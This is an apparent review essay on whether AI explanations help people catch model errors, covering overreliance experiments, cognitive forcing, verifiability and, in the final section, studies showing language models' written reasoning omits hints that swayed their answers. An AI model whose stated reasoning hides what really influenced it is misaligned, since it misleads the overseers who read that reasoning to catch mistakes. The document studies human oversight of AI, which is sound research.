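With the better model, the explanation modestly raises average accuracy, even though people now miss 140 of the model's 200 mistakes instead of 100. The average rises because the model gives four right answers for every wrong one, so a small gain in people's accuracy on the right answers outweighs a large loss on the wrong ones. At these rates, the explanation raises average accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 74% of the time. However accurate the model is, an overseer whose job is to catch mistakes would do worse with the explanation.

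People who accepted every answer from the better model would be right 80% of the time, more often than either group was. So when a model is much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with the model more often will probably raise their accuracy, even if it contains no information.

An experiment cannot detect whether explanations make people agree with wrong answers if it shows them only right ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Participants' accuracy was therefore the same as their rate of agreement with the AI, so more agreement always counted as improvement. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects.

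Researchers increasingly also report how often people accept an AI's wrong answers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions and 13 measured this overreliance. Even this measure can mislead, because someone who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it already. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so researchers could count how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

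### When people are about as accurate as the model

Several early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked at eight such studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that in all of them the model alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. The explanations may have helped only by making people agree with the model more often.

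Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on the LSAT. For the reviews, participants could earn an extra bonus only by scoring above 90%, so following the model blindly wouldn't earn it.

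About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually LIME highlights. Bansal and colleagues chose that combination of model and method because human judges had ranked its explanations highest, but nobody tested whether the highlights were faithful. For the LSAT, one of the researchers shortened the reasons in a preparation book and made up similar reasons for the wrong options. These reasons did not describe the model, so the LSAT results show how people respond to a supporting argument, not to a faithful explanation.

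On the beer reviews, people alone scored 0.82 and the model scored 0.84. People who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 0.89, and those who also saw highlights for that answer scored 0.88. That difference was not significant, and explanations didn't significantly improve on confidence in the other tasks either. The advice itself was useful, since every group that received it did better than both the model and people alone.

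On the beer reviews and the LSAT, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so on average the explanations seemed to do nothing.

Participants' comments suggest that some people agreed with wrong answers because they used the highlights to read faster. Of those who mentioned using the highlights, 27% for beer reviews and 32% for book reviews said they did this. One book review began with praise but ended with criticism, and the model wrongly called it positive. Someone who read only the highlighted praise would have agreed with the model. In a pilot study, also highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer made people less likely to follow the model's mistakes, but it didn't improve their overall accuracy.

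The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly on their own, so the model's mistakes were easy to spot. Participants learned the right answer after each review, and many may have stopped relying on the model. About 30% said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions. One participant stopped following its advice after getting two answers wrong.

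All participants in a review task saw the same eight wrong answers from the model, so the contrast between beer and books may depend on a few particular reviews. Still, the contrast shows that explanations don't always make people more gullible.

One of the researchers also highlighted the reviews by hand, choosing short, convincing passages. More people found these highlights helpful than LIME's (53% against 38% for beer reviews), but their decisions were no better. Bansal and colleagues concluded that an explanation should help people judge whether the model is right, and that making it as convincing as possible may be the wrong goal.

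### Whether the content makes a difference

People might agree with an AI's answer more often just because it comes with a reason. In 1978, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, and that a meaningless reason worked almost as well as a real one. People paid more attention to the reason when granting the request had greater consequences. If people respond to AI explanations the same way, the faithfulness of an explanation will hardly affect whether they agree in routine decisions.

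One way to find out is to give some people a placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no information about the model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, did this with 796 online workers. Each worker saw ten Airbnb listings, with price predictions from two models and a bar chart showing which facts most affected each model's prediction. Workers had to choose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings.

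One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all in New York, so the first model was the right choice. Some workers saw the exact weights of a linear model fitted by ridge or lasso, two standard methods. Others saw SHAP scores for a more complicated model, but nobody had tested those scores for faithfulness. The placebo group saw random numbers.

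| Explanation | Right choices, models with 19 facts | Right choices, models with eight more facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Exact weights (ridge) | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Exact weights (lasso) | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The placebo group scored 60.2% even though the random numbers it saw couldn't help. The screen also showed how far each model's prediction was from the listing's real price, and Dinu and colleagues suspect that the workers just picked the model with the smaller error, although the instructions warned against it. That strategy gives the right answer for five of the ten listings with the smaller set of facts and six of the ten with the larger set, almost exactly matching the placebo group's scores.

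With the larger set, people who saw exact ridge weights did worse than people who saw random numbers. The weights may have distracted them from the error, which was a crude but useful clue. But the groups' choices weren't equally difficult. With the larger set, the SHAP group's two models had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the ridge group's scored 0.61 and 0.46. The SHAP group may have done best because the gap between its models was wider. With the smaller set, the two ridge models were almost equally accurate, so nobody could have learned much from their weights.

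The experiment shows that even an exact explanation can do no better than a placebo explanation. It did not measure the effect of having any explanation at all, because every group received one.

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) included a group that saw a model's answers without explanations, and also measured whether the explanations shown to other groups matched the model. The 286 participants each classified 15 tweets as offensive or not, then classified the same tweets again while seeing the model's answers. Some saw the four words that had most influenced each answer highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights.

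To test the highlights, the researchers gave the model only those four words and checked whether its answer stayed the same. They called this fidelity, though it is closer to the sufficiency test for highlighted passages. The best model, which was 97% accurate, gave the same answer 98% of the time with the highlighted words and 74% of the time with random ones.

The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer in cases where they were right at first and the model was wrong.

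| Highlighted words | Switched to a wrong answer, model 97% accurate | Switched to a wrong answer, model 76% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words | 36% | 12% |
| Random words | 17% | 13% |
| None | 6% | 11% |

With the 97% accurate model, the highlights that had passed the test misled people most, which suggests that the content of the highlights matters. If a model wrongly calls a tweet offensive, the words that influenced it probably look offensive to a reader too, so highlighting them is more likely to make the mistake seem reasonable than highlighting four random words.

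The evidence is weak, though. The accurate model made only one mistake in each set of tweets, and each group had about 32 people, so 36% is at most 11 or 12 people and 6% is about two. Papenmeier and colleagues found a significant difference between the influential words and no highlights, but they described this measure as ambiguous and highly variable. The effect also disappeared with the 76% accurate model, which made three or four mistakes per set. When a model was wrong 97% of the time, no kind of highlight got people to follow it.

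Participants' behaviour also did not match the trust they reported. Among those who used the accurate model, the group that saw no highlights reported the most trust in it but was the least likely to agree with its wrong answers.

### Clinical experiments

Doctors have more expertise than most online workers and more reason to check the advice they get. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants judged whether it was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

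Three radiologists rated how clinically correct each explanation was, but nobody tested whether the explanations were faithful. A clinically correct explanation can still be unfaithful if, for example, it accurately describes a shadow on the lung that had no influence on the AI's answer.

Across all the X-rays, people were about equally accurate with all four versions. But when the AI was wrong, people with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, they were about 6 points more accurate than the other two groups. They were more willing to agree with the AI in both situations, and the gains and losses cancelled out in the average, as they had for Bansal and colleagues.

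Explanations misled people most when they were clinically sound but supported a wrong finding. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led people to agree. In cases like this, a written explanation made people 10.1% more likely to accept the AI's mistake, compared with no explanation.

The participants spent 43 seconds on an X-ray with a written explanation and 36 seconds on one without any explanation, so they weren't skimming. They also liked written explanations best, with 39% ranking them first, compared with 7% for heat maps. They thought the AI was less accurate with heat maps than with written explanations, although it was equally accurate with both. Kayser and colleagues suggest that fluent, confident medical language makes an AI seem more reliable.

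Poor heat maps seemed to help participants notice when the AI was wrong. But when a good heat map came with a wrong answer, or a poor one with a right answer, people were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. A doctor looking at a new X-ray can't tell beforehand which kind of case it is.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes another clinical experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant. These averages don't show whether the heat maps left the neurosurgeons' reactions unchanged or made them accept more of both the right and the wrong predictions. The study was one of only eight (15.7% of those covered) that the review rated as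 having a low risk of bias.

### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of the spread of scores.

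People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either result, and neither did showing the AI's confidence.

It mattered much more whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. When people were better, working with AI beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, involving people made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI led to opposite results:

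| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also know better when to overrule the AI. That would be a reason why explanations so rarely help. Someone who can't recognise a fake review may also fail to recognise a bad reason for calling it fake.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers give less attention to explanations. This is reasonable for a designer who cares only about overall accuracy, but their analysis provides little evidence about whether people catch mistakes. If explanations make people agree more often with both right and wrong answers, as they did in some of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, the effect on accuracy will often be close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that rare errors can matter more than average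 performance, for instance in bail decisions or radiology.

The experiments also varied widely, and the factors the researchers examined explained only part of that variation. They suspect that explanations may help with some kinds of AI and not others, but they had too few studies to tell. The analysis covers studies only up to June 2023, so it includes little evidence about the explanations that current language models write.

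### Experiments with newer language models

In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Two others measured how people responded to right and wrong answers. One of these gave a null result and the other a clearly positive one.

In the null experiment, 100 university students did puzzles in which they tried to find the missing picture in a pattern. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Also showing them an explanation written by a language model, a heat map or the probabilities the AI assigned to the possible answers made no significant difference.

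Students who saw written explanations corrected only 13 of 80 AI mistakes (16.2%), while those who saw probabilities corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%). However, the overall comparison between groups just missed statistical significance. These two groups also received answers from different AI models, so the explanations may not be the only reason for the gap.

The positive result came from 80 students answering LSAT questions with an AI's help. The AI, this time ChatGPT-5, was again right six times out of ten. The questions had more than two options, so students who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one. The formula therefore uses the share of the AI's mistakes that students corrected in place of 1 − b.

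| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reason written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations led students to accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. More agreement alone could not have produced this result, because students who accepted every answer would have scored 60%. The difference in accuracy between the group that saw these explanations and each of the other groups was highly significant. The expert reasons, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, again didn't clearly improve accuracy.

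The results of the two tasks may have differed because students could compare a written argument with a written question, whereas for the puzzles they had to translate words into shapes. But the experiments also used different AI models and explanations, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Each group had only 20 students, who saw four wrong answers each, so the increase from 27.5% to 47.5% represents 16 more corrections out of 80. Even the best group left more than half of the mistakes uncorrected. Nobody tested whether the explanations were faithful to how ChatGPT-5 reached its answers.

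Experienced people can do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. For the questions that teams discussed together, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before choosing a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but over 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

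Unlike the participants in most experiments, the players knew the subject, committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and could learn over many rounds which systems to trust. No group played without explanations, so the low rate of overreliance isn't evidence that explanations protected the players. When teams changed their answer, the explanation was the main reason in only 4.4% of cases, while agreement between AI systems was the reason in 54.8%.

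Gor and colleagues also compared the features of explanations that predicted a correct answer with those that predicted players would follow the AI. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an AI's answer was correct, but players were more likely to follow explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Only one feature, tying the answer to specific evidence in the question, was among the strongest predictors of both correctness and players' agreement.

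## When an explanation helps the reader check an answer

An explanation that ties an answer to specific evidence, as some did in the trivia tournaments, gives people something to check. Many explanations don't give people this, because they show why a model gave an answer but not whether the answer is right.

A model's reason helps people judge its answer only if they already know whether the reason is a good one. Suppose an app classifies a wild mushroom as edible, and a faithful explanation shows that it relied on the white gills and the ring around the stem. An experienced forager knows that the deadly death cap has both, and leaves the mushroom alone. A beginner learns from the same explanation why the app gave its answer, but still doesn't know whether to eat the mushroom.

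### Answers that people can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. In their main example, a model answers that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the model or solve the maze. If the model draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Even a faithful list of the squares that most influenced the model would be far less useful, because the person would still have to search for a path.

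Easy checking can make a person and a model better together than either is alone, even if the model is poor. Suppose a person can always tell when the model is right, and solves the problem alone when it is wrong. Then

team accuracy = m + (1 − m)h

where m is the model's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the problems the model gets wrong. In Fok and Weld's example, someone who is right 80% of the time reaches 82% with a model that is right only 10% of the time. With a model that is right 60% of the time, the same person would reach 92%.

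Some answers are easier to verify than others. If the model's path crosses a wall, its solution is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution. A path to one exit doesn't show which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit, though they would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

The same kind of explanation can also help readers check one answer but not another. If a model says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If a model says a film review is positive and highlights a sentence of praise, the reader can't, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

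Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision. If a model answers that 391 is not a prime number because 17 × 23 = 391, anyone can check the multiplication, whether or not the model found the answer that way. A faithful explanation may be impossible to check, as when it consists of the thousands of weights in a large linear model. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can be useful for other purposes, such as debugging a model or learning over time what it can do.

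A faithful explanation can sometimes expose a bad answer, for instance when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, and a model with a bad reason may still be right. A reader who does spot a bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 results from earlier experiments. People and the model together did better than either alone in all five cases where the explanation allowed people to check the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the same happened when people saw the model's answer and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and they did so after the results were published. The tasks also differed, so the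 list can't show that checking caused the difference.

### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more directly by varying how hard it was to check the answer. They think people weigh the effort of solving the problem or checking the answer against what they would gain, though not necessarily consciously, and accept wrong answers partly because checking isn't worth the effort.

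Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and checking would catch every mistake. Checking then raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 100%. If each right answer earns $0.50, checking is worth 10 cents on average, and if it earns $0.01, checking is worth a fifth of a cent. An explanation can make checking more attractive by reducing the effort, but not if reading it takes as much work as solving the problem.

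The five studies involved 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one. In most of the studies it was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The experimenters wrote the AI's answers and explanations themselves. Each explanation showed a valid path when the answer was right and a path through a wall when it was wrong. There was no real model for the explanations to be faithful or unfaithful to, so the studies tested only whether people used an explanation they could check.

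| What the experimenters changed | Maze size | How often people accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Added a drawn path to the AI's answer | 10 × 10 | No difference |
| Added a drawn path to the AI's answer | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Added a drawn path to the AI's answer | 50 × 50 | Less often |
| Replaced the drawn path with written directions | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | More often |
| Raised the bonus for a right answer from $0.01 to $0.50 | 50 × 50 | Less often |

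The drawn path made little difference in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

The written directions listed every step, as in "left, up, right", and contained the same information as the drawn path, but people had to trace them through the maze one word at a time. People who saw them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. The difference depended on how easily people could use the information, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure.

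In an exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people rarely accept a mistake once they notice it.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations by asking how much of a 100-credit reward they would give up to have one. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. People therefore valued an explanation more when it saved them more effort.

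These results may not apply to most uses of AI. In the mazes, every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke a rule everyone understood, but a wrong diagnosis may come with a heat map that looks normal. Nobody can check a prediction that someone will reoffend, because the outcome is in the future. The mazes were also low-stakes puzzles that some participants enjoyed, which may have made them more willing to check.

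Explanations from language models can also include things to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

### What an explanation can add for an ideal reader

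If explanations help by saving effort, someone who could think without effort should have no use for them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version of this. Let x be the model's input, ŷ its output and z the explanation. Let R be the best average score that anyone could achieve on a decision with the given information. Then

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

A fixed procedure computes the explanation from the model's input and output, so an ideal reasoner who already has both learns nothing more about the right decision from the explanation. If the reasoner has the whole input, the model's output adds nothing either, because the model computed it from that input.

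Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy. As in one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores 0.5. A biopsy is then worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 50%. Suppose also that there are four equally common kinds of patient, and that a model gives two points for a shadow on the scan and one for smoking. The model classes anyone with two or more points as high risk, and its explanation lists the facts that added points.

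| Patient | Chance of disease | Model's output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, smoker | 90% | High risk | Shadow, smoking |
| Shadow, non-smoker | 30% | High risk | Shadow |
| No shadow, smoker | 20% | Low risk | Smoking |
| No shadow, non-smoker | 10% | Low risk | None |

An ideal doctor who has read the records orders a biopsy only for smokers with a shadow. The average score is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.6, with or without the explanation.

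A hurried doctor who sees only "high risk" can't tell the first two kinds of patient apart. Their average chance of disease is 60%, so the doctor orders a biopsy for both and scores (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.55. The explanation shows which of them smoke, which raises the score to 0.6. But the score rises only if the doctor knows that a shadow without smoking is usually harmless. A doctor who thinks any shadow calls for a biopsy would still score 0.55, even though the explanation is exact.

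The proof assumes that the reader has the input, knows how often each combination of facts goes with each outcome, and can use all of this without effort. Real readers fall short on all three, so an explanation of this kind could still help them, but only if it saves them effort or supplies something they lack.

The limit also doesn't necessarily apply to questions about the model itself. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and an explanation from inside the network may distinguish them. Guo and colleagues tried a task in which the reader used a list of a network's most important features to tell whether its training data had included toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the information that an ideal reader could have used. Another language model, standing in for a human reader, became only 2 percentage points more accurate with three features and 4 points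 more accurate with five. No people took part, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a human auditor would do.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with people. Explanations hardly changed people's accuracy on the beer and book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The reanalysis suggests this was because the explanations contained almost no useful information that people hadn't already used in their own judgments. On fake hotel reviews, which people judge badly, heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points, but random heat maps raised it by 7. Much of the 10-point gain may therefore have had nothing to do with what the heat maps showed.

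They disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to let people verify the answer. A warning that a model is often wrong doesn't show whether its answer is right in a particular case, but it can prompt a doctor to rely on what they can see for themselves. Fok and Weld allow for something similar when an explanation exposes an obvious flaw in the model. The two sides mostly disagree about how often such indirect help is enough to improve decisions.

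### Making people decide or wait first

People may ignore an explanation even when they could use it to catch a mistake. One remedy is to make them think about the problem before they can accept the model's answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with explanations that estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. The AI was right about which ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the other cases, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

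Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The three forcing methods didn't differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
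| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected. But they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI did, and forcing did not improve their accuracy overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Being more sceptical seems to have led them to reject some of the AI's good advice. An overseer who mainly has to catch mistakes might still accept that trade-off.

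People found the forcing versions more complex. They also tended to like and trust a version less the more it helped them when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might well pick one that makes the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped participants who said they enjoyed hard thinking more than those who enjoyed it less. When the AI was wrong, both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient to remove, but only the first group got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Its success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the other group's rose from 3% to about 6%. The first group was also the one that liked and trusted forcing less than immediate explanations.

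The experiment also suggests a problem with tests that ask people to predict a model's output. Buçinca and colleagues argue that such tests are a strong kind of forcing, because people have to study the explanation to answer. In ordinary work people can ignore the explanation, so these tests may overstate how much it will help.

The house-price experiment in which people made their own estimates first fits these results, because they corrected the model better than people did in the earlier experiments. But deciding first can't make up for an explanation that is hard to use. In the picture-puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people also gave their own answers first, yet explanations raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. Those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed,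 which helps only if that confidence is justified.

### Newer tests of forcing

Forcing people to slow down every time is annoying, so Buçinca and colleagues suggested doing it only when it is likely to help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that did this by tracking how much people trusted an AI. When their trust was above 8 out of 10, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing its advice before deciding. The wait helped them rely on the AI more appropriately and make more accurate decisions. When their trust was below 5, they saw a message for ten seconds saying the AI was "thinking" before it gave its advice, but this did not help.

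Another approach is to show only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, in which 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 corrected errors in short texts. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that partial solutions were less effective than complete ones, which take less work to check.

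Forcing can also take the form of questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a step-by-step plan before drafting each text. Some people had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Combining the two questions may have been no better or even worse. As in the meal experiment, people's preferences didn't match what worked, since they thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

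*Engaging with AI* (2025), however, found that people still tended to follow an AI's wrong answers after reflective questions had prompted them to think more critically. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric predictions of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. The forcing worked especially poorly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. Predictions of violence are very hard to check, so slowing people down may only give them more time with information that can't settle the question.

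Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and classed the effects of the remedies as positive in seven, negative in five and unclear in six. Forcing was only one of the remedies, but the mixed results are a reason to test each one on the task where people will use it.

The best time to show people the AI's answer may also depend on how much time they have. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites an experiment in which early access to a language model helped people think critically under time pressure but could make them worse at it when they had enough time. The paper itself compares people who must work on a problem to unlock the AI's help with people who only wait about as long. This comparison can help show whether forcing works by making people think or just by slowing them down.

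Most of this evidence comes from experiments that lasted a single session, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. A radiologist who has to give an opinion before seeing the AI's might do so carefully in the first week but, after several months, click any answer just to see the AI's.

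## How people misread written reasoning

A language model usually writes out some reasoning before answering a hard question, and people often treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Nobody has shown that the text is faithful in general, and researchers have repeatedly found that it leaves things out. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions, always favouring a wrong option. They found 40 questions on which the hint made an open model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that option. For each question, they picked out a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

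A reader can understand every sentence of a model's written reasoning and still be misled, because the text may be wrong about what influenced the model. Readers can also misjudge how the model used the sentences that did influence it. Better reasoning text might fix the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains why the second problem might arise. A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it has only the text so far to work from. The paper compares this to a person whose memory disappears every ten seconds, and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The person would write whatever helped them continue, which might mean little to anyone else.

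Working notes can be useful without being a good explanation. For example, a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 can use the earlier numbers to find the next one, but those numbers don't show which formula it used. The program would work just as well if it added 10 to every number it stored and subtracted 10 before using the number again, and a reader would then see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. This example doesn't show that language models actually write in a private code.

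### The sentence-deletion study

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tests how well people can tell which sentences a model relied on. To identify those sentences, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time, kept the rest of the reasoning up to a chosen later sentence, and had the model write that later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they concluded that it depended on the deleted sentence. The model always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling could not have caused the change.

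A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted ratings of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and ignored the ratings in between.

The study built 50 questions from the reasoning of two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 simple maths problems. In each question, participants read some reasoning text and picked which one of four marked sentences would change a later sentence if deleted. They were also shown how the changed sentence would begin. All 80 participants had university degrees, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

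On average, people chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People who had studied science or technology did no better than others, nor did people who knew about reasoning text. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options were:

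- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no real difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the original problem.

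The average combines very different results for the models. People were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% of the time about Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. They therefore tended to choose the wrong sentences in Qwen-3's text, rather than just being confused by it. Each model had only about 25 questions, though, so a few unusual ones could explain part of the gap.

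Agreement among readers wasn't a reliable guide either. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right on 10 of them, or 40%. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Random guesses would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time, so it isn't clear that the popular choices were better than chance.

### What a changed sentence shows

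Levy and colleagues' test is too narrow to establish their conclusion that people understand reasoning text in a fundamentally different way from how models use it. In the sprint problem, the calculation is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres, whether the model mentions the 60 metres now or two sentences later. Because the test covered only the next sentence, a change in the order of the reasoning counted as much as a change in the argument.

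Sometimes only the wording changed. In a problem about a dance class, the model originally wrote "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and after the deletion it began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", which is another way of doing the same calculation.

In another problem, the model worked out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Deleting its opening words, "Okay, let's see", made it go straight to the conclusion instead. Most participants had wrongly predicted that deleting the calculation of the discounted price would change the next sentence. That calculation matters far more to the answer than the opening words do, so participants may still have understood how the model solved the problem.

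Always choosing the model's most probable word could also exaggerate small influences. If two continuations are almost equally likely, deleting a few unimportant words may switch the model from one to the other.

People did well on some questions where the deleted sentence contained a result the model needed. In another question about the dance class, most participants correctly chose the sentence that calculated how many students remained. Without that sentence, the model checked what "remaining" meant before continuing.

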